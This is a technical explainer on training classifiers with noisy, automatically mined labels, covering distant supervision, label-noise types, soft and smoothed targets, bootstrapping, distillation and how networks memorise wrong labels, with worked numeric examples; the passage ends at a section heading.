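# Confidence-weighted soft labels for training on noisy, automatically mined data

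## What is mined supervision, and how do its errors spread?

Mined supervision is training data labelled by a program instead of a person. Most machine-learning classifiers learn from examples paired with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "dog", or a question with a passage that answers it. Having people supply those answers is slow and expensive, so engineers often write a program that guesses them from a database, the layout of a web page or a keyword search. Each guess, for instance that a particular passage answers a particular question, is a mined link. Programs produce millions of these links, and some are wrong.

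Confidence-weighted soft labels are one defence. The engineer replaces the flat "yes" on each link with a probability based on a model's confidence, often moves that probability part of the way back towards certainty (sharpening), and gives doubtful links less weight in training. How well this works depends on what kind of mistakes the miner makes and whether the model is less confident about the mistaken links.

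### Where mined links come from

One method matches a database to text. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) used Freebase, a large public database of facts. If Freebase records a relation between two names, any Wikipedia sentence that contains both names is labelled as an example of that relation. This method had 1.8 million facts to match, while a standard hand-labelled collection of the time held about 17,000 examples. Freebase records, for instance, that Virginia contains Richmond and that France contains Nantes. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is a good example of one place containing another, but a sentence about the Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France gets the same label even though it has little to do with geography.

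In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) checked 100 such links by hand for each of three relations. Depending on the relation, 10% to 20% of the Wikipedia sentences did not express it, compared with 20% to 38% of the sentences from *New York Times* articles. Newspapers often mention people together with their countries because something happened there, and rarely say that the person is a citizen.

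Mined images get their labels from nearby text. For *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) collected over 5 billion web images and their alt-text, the short description a page's author can attach to an image. Their filters removed small images, text without a noun or a preposition, and pairs in which no word of the text matched what an image classifier found. Only 0.2% of the candidates survived, and the finished dataset holds about 3.3 million pairs. Three people rated each caption in a sample of 4,000. All three called the caption good in 78.5% of cases, and a majority did in 90.3%, so about one caption in ten still fails by majority vote after filtering. *ReCon* (2025), which deals with training on mismatched pairs, puts the share of mismatched or weakly matched pairs in the same dataset at 3% to 20%. The width of that range suggests that deciding what counts as "weakly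 matched" is partly subjective.

When questions are paired with passages, the usual clue is whether the passage contains the answer. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gathered 95,000 trivia questions with known answers, searched for documents, and kept those that contained the answer. One question asks which 1961 commando film the Dodecanese Campaign inspired. A sentence that describes *The Guns of Navarone* only as a 1961 war film passes the test, though it never mentions the campaign. When a human annotator tried to answer from the documents alone, the Wikipedia evidence was sufficient for 79.7% of questions and the web evidence for 75.4%. Looser rules do worse. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) linked questions from the same collection to any document that named both the question's main subject and the answer. In a manual check of 300 links,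 33% led to a document that could answer the question, and another 27% to one that was relevant but not sufficient.

Modern search relies on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that related texts lie close together. Most of these models now begin their training on mined pairs, according to *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (Takehi et al., 2025). For example, a forum post's title stands in for a query and the post for its answer.

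### Hard labels, soft labels and confidence

A question and a passage can be classified as a "match" or "no match". A hard label gives one class probability 1 and the other 0. A soft label divides the probability between the classes, say 0.9 on "match" and 0.1 on "no match". These probabilities are never negative and always sum to 1.

A classifier produces a distribution of the same form. It first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

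qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2.2 for "match" and 0 for "no match" become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The model's confidence is the higher probability, here 0.90.

Training compares this prediction q with the label p by means of a loss, a number that grows as the two move apart. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

L(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

With a hard label, the loss reduces to one term, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. If the label is "match", the loss is 0.105 when the model gives "match" a probability of 0.9, 0.511 at 0.6, and 2.303 at 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, so a wrong link that the model rightly gives a low probability affects it much more than a correct link that it already gives a high probability. Large networks tend to learn the simple, correct patterns first and later fit individual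 wrong labels, a process researchers call memorisation.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a miner is calibrated, about 80% of the links it scores at 0.8 are right. Softmax makes a model's outputs sum to 1, but it does not guarantee calibration. A model can give 0.9 to answers that are right only two times in three.

### Kinds of error

The noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, is by itself a poor guide to how much harm the errors do. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built test sets by degrading images and table records and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed on some of these sets in ways they did not when fallible annotators produced a comparable amount of noise.

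Symmetric noise is the simplest kind. With K classes and an error probability δ, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − δ and receives each of the other labels with probability δ/(K − 1). A crawler that attached captions to random images would produce something close to it. Researchers also create it deliberately. The experiments in *PCSR* (2025), another paper on mismatched image-caption pairs, shuffle 20% to 80% of the pairs in two standard collections. Symmetric errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, so with ten classes and half of all labels wrong, 50% of a class's examples still have the true label, and less than 6% have any given wrong one.

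Under class-conditional noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. A transition matrix describes this noise completely. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i carries label j. For example, the noise would be class-conditional if a database matcher labelled 30% of all sentences about managing directors as "founder", whatever their wording, and never made the opposite mistake. Hand checks by Riedel and colleagues suggest that real miners' errors have at least this much structure. Counted by the label the matcher assigned, nationality links failed about twice as often as containment links in both text collections.

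Label errors usually depend on the input too, which makes the noise instance-dependent. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish search model, gives an example. Its training pairs come from cutting documents into passages and using each document's title as the query. A second passage from the same document tends to rank near the top for that title, so a miner that looks for high-ranking wrong answers will label it "no match" even though it is relevant. Because similar inputs get the same wrong label, a model can learn these errors as if they were a real pattern.

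Open-set noise consists of examples whose true class is not among the available labels. *Neural relation extraction* (2020), a survey, gives the sentence "The greatest mistake of Bill Gates cost Microsoft", which a database matcher labels "founder". If the classifier must choose from a fixed list of relations without a "none of these" option, no correct label exists. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the research on noisy labels leaves out open-set noise, even though it is very common in web data.

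Label noise can be surprisingly harmless. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 30% or 60% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with randomly labelled pictures from a different collection. The network still reached 95.11% accuracy in both cases, and retraining without the added pictures lowered accuracy to 93.77% and 90.98%, respectively. The added pictures did not contradict the labels on the genuine images, and they apparently still helped the network learn useful visual features. When 40% of labels were instead swapped between similar-looking classes, removing the wrong ones raised accuracy from 89.36% to 93.27%. It would be rash to assume that the first result holds for mined text, because the Gates sentence contains exactly the names that a genuine "founder" sentence would, whereas a stray picture under a random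 label supports no particular mistake.

### Two routes for an error

A wrong link can spread error directly by teaching the model something false. In an example from Riedel and colleagues, Freebase records that Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners. A newspaper sentence calls McNamee "a managing director at Elevation Partners", and the matcher labels it "founder". Training then gives some positive weight to the phrase "a managing director at". When the model later processes a sentence about a managing director of another company, who did not found it, it predicts "founder".

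Missing links do similar damage in search models. The training loss typically compares one passage marked as relevant with a batch of others, and treats all the others as non-matches by default, including any relevant passage the miner overlooked. *ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabelling these passages, explains that such false negatives push the model's representations away from content it should find. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) found at least one false negative in up to 56% of the training pairs from MS MARCO, a widely used search collection, compared with about 3% in the cleanest dataset examined.

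Wrong links can also do little harm, at least when the mining is careful. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained one search model on passages chosen by human annotators and another on mined passages, using the top keyword-search result that contained the answer to each question. The model trained on human-chosen passages ranked a passage containing the answer first for 44.9% of questions, compared with 43.9% for the model trained on mined ones.

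The other route is a feedback loop, in which the model's mistakes become labels for the next round of data. Suppose the model from the McNamee example adds its false "founder" prediction to the database. The matcher then treats every sentence that mentions this director and company as an example of founding, including one that reports when the director was hired. The next model learns from those sentences and wrongly treats new phrases as signs of founding. Mintz and colleagues describe this drift in earlier systems that started with a few seed facts and alternated between finding phrases and finding more facts.

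Neural networks have the same problem. In self-training, a teacher model learns from the mined labels, and its predictions then serve as labels, called pseudo-labels, for a student model. Engineers commonly keep only the confident pseudo-labels, to stop the teacher's errors from reaching the student. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* that this works on easy tasks but is fragile on hard ones, where the teacher has already learned the miner's biases and repeats them with high confidence. The filter then lets the errors through, and each student learns them too (this is called confirmation bias). Their remedy relies on information from outside this loop, in the form of a small set of clean, human-labelled examples.

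Mining now uses models at several steps, so it is easy to create a feedback loop by accident. *MOSAIC* (2025), a method for adapting embedding models to specialist text, keeps a mined pair only if an existing embedding model ranks the document high for its query. Models also increasingly write the captions, often for good reason. In *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image-text dataset, human raters preferred the longer captions from two recent models to the original web text.

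On the direct route, the number of wrong labels is fixed once mining ends, but in a feedback loop it can grow with every round. Confidence-weighted soft labels can reduce the effect of these errors in both cases, because a wrong link with low confidence has less influence on training. However, the confidence also comes from a model, so it may be unreliable on the same examples as the labels.

### A running example

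Suppose a miner produces 10,000 question-passage links and marks them all "match", 8,000 with confidence 0.9 and 2,000 with confidence 0.6. If the miner is calibrated, the links divide as follows.

| Miner's confidence | Links | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,400 | 1,600 |

The noise rate is 16%, somewhat higher than in the captions that Sharma and colleagues had rated and somewhat lower than in the TriviaQA documents. The uncertain links make up a fifth of the data and contain half of the errors, though most uncertain links are still correct. Training with hard labels ignores the difference between uncertain links and the rest, because it treats each of the 10,000 links as a "match" with probability 1.

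The table is correct only if the miner is calibrated. If only 80% of the links with confidence 0.9 were right, that group would contain 1,600 wrong links and the overall noise rate would be 24%, but the confidences used in training would be the same.

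## What does a soft target change in training?

A soft target changes the probability that training moves the model toward. If a link has the hard label "match", every training step on that link raises the model's probability of a match, however high it already is. If the target is 0.6, training raises the probability when it is below 0.6 and lowers it when it is above. Giving the link a smaller weight instead makes each step smaller but doesn't change its direction.

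### The gradient of cross-entropy

For each raw score zₖ, called a logit, the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as that score rises. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score if the gradient is negative and lower it if the gradient is positive.

The gradient follows from the softmax and cross-entropy formulas above. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log qₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Now put this into the cross-entropy, L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, where p is the target and q the prediction. Because the target's probabilities sum to 1, the result is

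L = −Σₖ pₖzₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

As zₖ rises, the first term changes at the rate −pₖ. The second changes at the rate exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just qₖ. Adding the two gives

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the target, for any hard or soft target whose probabilities sum to 1. Many papers swap the letters and write p − q, with p as the prediction. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) uses this notation and notes that the gradient always lies between −1 and 1.

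### Softening versus down-weighting

Take one of the 2,000 links in the running example that have confidence 0.6. An engineer could train on it as a plain "match", use 0.6 as the target, or keep the hard label and multiply the loss by 0.6. Multiplying the loss multiplies the gradient by the same factor. The gradients on the "match" score are:

| Model's probability of a match | Hard label | Soft target of 0.6 | Hard label, weight 0.6 |
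|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.06 |

At 0.5, all three raise the score, and the soft target raises it least. At 0.9, the soft target lowers the score, while both versions of the hard label still raise it.

With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that, for a target η, the only minimum is at a difference of log(η/(1 − η)). This is 0.41 for a target of 0.6 and 2.20 for a target of 0.9. For a hard label the formula divides by zero, and the best difference is infinite. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) show that training a linear classifier on hard labels pushes the scores towards infinity when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the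 parameters classifies every training example correctly. Even slight softening makes the scores cluster around a finite value.

Weighting an example by w turns its hard-label gradient into w(q − 1), which is still zero only at q = 1. Weights do change the result when a model has to give the same prediction to examples with different labels. For example, if a model cannot distinguish 100 links labelled "match" from 100 labelled "no match", equal weights lead it to predict a match probability of 0.5. Weighting the "match" links by 0.6 and the others by 1 lowers that to 60/160, or 0.375. But a large network can often fit every example separately, and then training still pushes q towards 1 for each of them.

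Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks trained with different class weights ended up agreeing on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure uses majority votes of nine networks. Penalising large parameters restored some of the class weights' effect.

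Weights change the order in which a network learns distinctions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With ordinary training, the network took about 183 steps to tell the two rare digits apart. With extra weight on the rare digits, it was learning all the distinctions by step 70. In a simplified model of the same problem, they prove that weighted and unweighted training end in the same place. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) has a related theorem for a class of very wide networks, which shows that positive weights change the path of training but not the problem that its end point solves.

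These experiments weighted whole classes, and nobody in them was trying to suppress wrong links. Still, the same reasoning suggests that a network will memorise a wrong link with weight 0.6 later than one with weight 1, but will memorise it eventually if training goes on long enough. Only a weight of zero removes the link altogether. (How to choose the weights is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

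However, a stopping point is not always desirable. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares the two approaches for language models trained on pairs of answers labelled by which is better. A method that used the soft label as its target fitted the data accurately but put its highest probability on low-reward answers. A method that shrank the gradient for uncertain pairs could favour high-reward ones. If the aim is to pick the best answer and the probabilities don't matter, 0.6 may be too low a stopping point.

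### Why 0.6 can be the right target

Consider all 2,000 uncertain links together. If the miner is calibrated, 1,200 are right and 800 are wrong. Suppose that the model cannot tell which are which and gives every one the same probability q of being a match. If someone had checked all the links by hand, the average loss on the true labels would be

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This equals the loss for a soft target of 0.6, so both have their minimum at q = 0.6. The loss for the hard "match" label leaves out the second term.

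| Probability given to all 2,000 links | Loss on true labels | Loss with target 0.6 | Loss with hard "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

A model that moves its predictions from 0.6 to 0.99 has a much lower hard-label loss, but on the true labels it does far worse than a model that gives every link 0.5. Down-weighting doesn't help with this, because multiplying the last column by 0.6 leaves its minimum at 1.

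The argument depends on the confidence scores being calibrated. Suppose that only 80% of the links with confidence 0.9 are right. Training with a target of 0.9 then settles at a score difference of 2.20, whereas the true labels would give 1.39. Adding more links with the same bias will not correct this error. The soft target is still better than a hard label, which pushes the score difference up without limit.

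The two losses agree only when the model gives every link in the group the same probability. A better model might give the 1,200 right links a probability of 0.9 and the 800 wrong ones 0.1. Its loss on the true labels would be 0.105, but its loss with a target of 0.6 on every link would be 1.16, much worse than the 0.673 it would get by giving every link 0.6. A single confidence for the group therefore trains the model to match how often these links are right, but discourages it from separating the right ones from the wrong ones. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with softened labels in general: they weaken the wrong labels, but can also leave the model underfitting the clean ones.

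### Four sources of soft targets

The simplest source is uniform smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced as label smoothing. It takes a small amount ε of probability from the given label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target becomes (1 − ε) × given label + ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, the labelled class gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. This lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The purpose was to stop the network from becoming overconfident, and the method makes no attempt to find wrong labels. In the running example every link would get a target of 0.95, whether its confidence was 0.9 or 0.6. Smoothing also introduces a bias of its own, as Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) explain in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*: the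 average of smoothed targets estimates a smoothed version of the true probabilities. For a group of links that really are 90% matches, smoothing the true labels with ε = 0.1 would give 0.86. (A later section compares label smoothing with other defences.)

The miner's score is more informative because it differs between links. *Snorkel* (2017), a system that turns the outputs of several labelling programs into probabilities, trains its final model on the expected loss. For a link with probability 0.6, this is 0.6 times the loss for a match plus 0.4 times the loss for a non-match, which equals the loss for a soft target of 0.6. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a language model labels each sentence and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. That score, converted to a probability, becomes the target for the chosen class, and the other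 classes share the rest. The paper warns that such scores are often miscalibrated and vary with the wording of the prompt.

With more than two classes, a confidence score doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability among the other classes. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, split the error of a soft label into two parts. One depends on whether the target gives the labelled class the right probability, and the other on whether it divides the rest correctly. They conclude that the useful extra information is about the other classes. For question-passage links, the second part is zero because "no match" is the only other class, so a well-calibrated confidence score is enough to set the target.

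A model's prediction supplies a full distribution over the classes. In distillation, a large teacher model's probabilities become the training targets for a smaller student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The probabilities of the wrong answers are useful too. For example, the teacher might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck, but a much smaller probability of being a carrot. The teacher's probabilities are often so close to 0 and 1 that these differences barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues used a setting called temperature to soften them.

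"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested soft targets on speech recognition. A model trained with hard labels on all the data classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly. With only 3% of the data, it reached 44.5%, and then its accuracy fell sharply unless training stopped early. With soft targets on the same 3%, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping. This is good evidence that soft targets can carry a lot of information and limit overfitting, but we can learn little from it about wrong labels. The soft targets came from a model trained on the full dataset, so they also carried information from the other 97%.

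### Blending the label with a prediction

The fourth source, a blend, keeps part of the given label and takes the rest from a model:

target = λ × given label + (1 − λ) × prediction

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the given label in the target. If a link is labeled "match" and the model gives a match a probability of 0.2, the target for "match" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 with λ = 0.5, and 0.84 with λ = 0.8. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on the blended target equals λ times the loss against the label plus (1 − λ) times the loss against the prediction. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) uses this to show that distillation that also trains on the original label is a form of blending, at least without extra temperature. Label smoothing fits the same formula, with a uniform distribution in place of the model's prediction.

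Blending is slightly older than the other two methods. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) mixed each label with the model's current prediction during training. They reasoned that as the model improves, its predictions can increasingly override labels that don't fit what it has learned. They also warned that distrusting the labels too much risks producing "a delusional agent". Their soft version mixes in the model's probabilities, with λ = 0.95 in the experiment on handwritten digits. The hard version mixes in only the model's most probable class, with λ = 0.8.

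Blending a label with the model's own current probabilities, q, gives the target λ × label + (1 − λ) × q. If the program treats this target as fixed during the step, prediction minus target is λ(q − label), which is the gradient of a hard label with weight λ. The blend therefore weakens the push towards the label but doesn't create a stopping point short of it. If the program also differentiates through the prediction inside the target, an extra term pushes the model towards greater confidence in whichever class it already prefers.

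The hard version does create a stopping point, but λ = 0.8 sets it too high to keep the model from fitting a wrong label. Suppose a link is wrongly labelled "match" and the model gives a match a probability of 0.2. The target is 0.8, so the gradient is −0.6, compared with −0.8 for the plain label. The wrong label still pushes the probability up, but less strongly. Once the probability passes 0.5, the model's preferred class is also "match", and the target jumps to 1. With two classes, the probability of a wrong label can stay below 0.5 indefinitely only if λ is below 0.5. This fits a finding in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) that bootstrapping with one fixed λ for all examples does not prevent a network from fitting the wrong labels.

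The original results were nevertheless encouraging, perhaps because a weaker push is enough if training ends in time. On photographs of facial expressions, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, soft bootstrapping 85.6% and hard bootstrapping 86.8%. On handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels, the hard version again helped much more than the soft one. Both versions improved the detection of people in images where many people had no label, raising average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 30.9% to 43.6% (soft) and 44.6% (hard). The soft version's gain there is larger than the algebra for a fixed target would suggest, so the extra push towards confidence probably matters in that task.

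A prediction from a separate model avoids some of these problems. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) trained a teacher on a small set of clean labels and blended its predictions with the noisy labels of a larger set. They argue that a model's own predictions are too closely correlated with the noisy labels to correct them, and in their experiments the separate teacher did better than bootstrapping. They also show that the best value for λ is R_s/(R_s + R_y), where R_y is the average squared error of the labels and R_s is that of the predictions. With this λ, the blend is more accurate than either the labels or the predictions alone.

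This derivation assumes that the two errors cancel on average, which is too optimistic for hard labels. If a link is wrongly labelled "match", the label is too high, and so is any prediction above zero. Suppose that a separate model gives the 8,400 right links in the running example a probability of 0.8 and the 1,600 wrong ones 0.2. The average squared error is then 0.16 for the labels and 0.04 for the predictions, so the formula gives λ = 0.2 and an expected error of 0.032. The actual error of that blend is 0.042, slightly worse than using the predictions alone. The best λ is about 0.06, and it gives almost no improvement over the predictions. Blending is more useful when the label and the prediction have errors of similar size on different links.

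### What current methods keep

Bootstrapping appeared in December 2014, distillation in March 2015 and label smoothing in December 2015. Most later methods for correcting labels keep the linear blend and the cross-entropy loss, but change how they choose λ. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* gives each example its own λ, so the target comes from the label for examples that look clean and mostly from the prediction for suspicious ones. This worked better than a fixed value. According to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), many well-known methods now do something similar, using a single score for how clean the label seems. The paper argues that a low score for the label does not make the prediction trustworthy, because the model may already have learned the same error. Its method scores the label and the prediction separately.

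Some recent systems blend the label with a model's prediction for only some examples. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) uses videos labelled on a four-level scale of how engaged a person seems. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, also predicts the level. The method mixes the label and the prediction when they differ by one level, and keeps a hard label for unambiguous cases.

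A fixed λ is also still in use. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains language models to state how confident they are in an answer. The target is the average of the model's success rate on that question and a 1 or 0 for whether this particular answer is right. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. An earlier method used the success rate alone, which gave both answers 0.4, and its targets were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Giving all 2,000 uncertain links a target of 0.6 has the same defect. Blending in the model's prediction can fix this only if the prediction differs between the right links and the wrong ones.

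## Why can a model's predictions be more accurate than the labels it learned from?

A model uses the same parameters for all its examples, so its prediction for one example also depends on the labels of similar ones. If most of those labels are right, the model can learn the right answer for the whole group, including the mislabeled examples.

### The majority condition

When a group of inputs is so alike that a classifier has to give them all the same answer, the answer that agrees with the most labels is the most frequent label in the group. If the true class is still the most frequent label in every such group, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels.

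This condition can hold even under heavy noise. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, 40% of a class's examples keep the true label and only about 6.7% get any particular wrong one. The true label remains the most common until the noise rate reaches 90%, when all ten labels are equally common. With two classes, the limit is 50%. In simulations, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, found that accuracy stayed close to the best possible as noise increased, then dropped abruptly at these thresholds.

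Past the limit, training on the labels can make a model less accurate than guessing. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave every handwritten digit in a training set a wrong label, chosen evenly from the other nine. Their network learned to rule out the correct digit, so it classified only 0.5% of new digits correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

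Errors that favour a single class do damage at much lower noise rates. If a database matcher labels 55% of the sentences about managing directors as "founder", the classifier that best fits the labels wrongly predicts "founder" for all of these sentences, even though the noise rate is lower than in the ten-class example.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if every input has one certain true class, the best classifier is unchanged exactly when each input is more likely to get its true label than any other single label, even if the noise depends on the input. They also prove that if some inputs are ambiguous, only symmetric noise below the limit is safe for every possible dataset, although its rate may vary between inputs. For example, suppose a certain wording describes a managing director 60% of the time and a founder 40% of the time. If the matcher mislabels 30% of the managing directors as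 founders and never makes the opposite mistake, "founder" appears on 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of these sentences. Most managing directors still have the right label, but the best guess for this wording has changed to "founder".

In the running example, the miner marked all 10,000 links "match", so those labels alone can't teach a model that 1,600 of them are wrong. The evidence for that has to come from the non-matches that training draws from other questions. Suppose 3,000 of these non-matches resemble the wrong links. Then 3,000 of 4,600 similar pairs, or 65%, have the right label, and the best classifier labels them all "no match". With only 1,000 similar non-matches, the share is 38%, and the best classifier labels them all "match". The second case is a real danger because a wrong link typically contains the answer to its question, while a randomly chosen passage rarely does.

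Noise also slows learning where the most frequent label is correct. In the ten-class example, the true class leads each rival by 33 percentage points, compared with 100 if the labels were clean. The part of Zhu and colleagues' error bound that shrinks with more data is proportional to 1/(lead × √n), where n is the number of examples. A lead one third as large therefore needs nine times as many examples for the same guarantee. Where the most frequent label is wrong, more data doesn't help, and no method that learns only from the noisy labels can avoid errors without further assumptions. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) had already proved a similar lower bound on error for two classes, proportional to the noise level.

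Even when people mislabel many images, the correct label can still be the most frequent one for most images. In the worst of several sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40.2% are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most frequent label is wrong for no more than about 4% of images. They trained a linear classifier on these labels as if they were clean, using features from DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels. Its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 96.3% for the best method designed for noisy labels. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, it beat the best such method by 83.2% to 73.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, because DINOv2 had learned from a much larger collection of images.

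A large network can treat every example as its own group, which a linear classifier on fixed features has little capacity to do. We therefore can't predict the result of the network's training from the majority condition alone.

### Shared patterns before individual errors

The gradient formula explains why a large network might still learn the right pattern first. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, 40 of 100 images from one class have the correct label, and each wrong class is the label for about 6.7 of them. If an untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the 100 gradients add up to 10 − 40 = −30 on the true class's score and 10 − 6.7 = +3.3 on each wrong class's score. If the network relies on features that the images share, training therefore raises the true class's score and lowers the others for all 100 images, including those with a wrong label.

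The sums reach zero when the network gives the true class 0.4 and each of the others about 0.067. By then the true class is the top prediction for every image. But an image wrongly labelled "cat" still has a gradient of −0.93 on its "cat" score. To lower the loss further, the network has to memorise details that distinguish this image from the rest.

Baygorrea and Gomes recorded both stages in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with label errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

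| Noise rate | Mislabelled digits given their true class after 5 epochs | Best accuracy on new digits | Accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Accuracy on new digits peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epoch 10, and by the end the network repeated more than 96% of the wrong labels. Its final accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in the training set, so it had lost almost all the benefit of learning from the majority of labels. These are easy images with artificial noise, and the stages may overlap more on harder data.

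Language models similarly learn the general rule before they memorise wrong labels. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the sums. They scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the true digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, and after step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong ones. Even then, a middle layer held the true digit in about half of these cases, and the wrong digit appeared mainly at the final layer. Accuracy on new sums stayed nearly perfect, which suggests that a model can memorise a few errors without losing the general rule.

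For large pretrained models, the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each maths problem several times and earns a reward when its answer matches the label. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with half of the labels wrong. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same pace on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, but accuracy on the mislabelled problems later fell behind.

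Yang and colleagues explain this by the parameters that all problems share: learning to solve a correctly labelled problem also helps with a mislabelled one. They prove that the true answer gains on the wrong label early in training under three conditions. The model must start out preferring the true answer. Updates from correct labels must help on mislabelled problems by at least some amount γ. And the noise rate must be below

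γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong labels. If the two strengths are equal, the limit is one half for γ = 1 and one third for γ = 0.5.

They also used the early answers to correct labels, replacing a label with the model's most common answer if that answer had stayed the same and had been growing more common. With half of the labels wrong, this raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. In that test, the wrong labels were strings the model was unlikely to produce, so they made those problems useless for training but didn't reward a false answer. When the wrong labels were answers the model produced, the method still raised scores by an average of 3.9 points across noise rates.

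*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which BERT, an older pretrained language model, first fitted the data, then settled and finally memorised. It also reports that methods that train only a few extra parameters are generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%, apparently because they have less capacity to memorise. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), language models tolerate many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as one miscalculation, but few logical errors that corrupt every later step.

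Networks can also fit the wrong labels before the right ones. This happened in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) with networks learning arithmetic, and a similar order appeared with handwritten digits. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a right one. Its experiments computed each update from the whole training set, whereas Baygorrea and Gomes used small batches. Du and colleagues mention another exception, called grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it learns the general rule. An early version of a model is therefore often a good source of corrected labels, but it may not be on a new task.

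### Self-distillation as extra shrinkage

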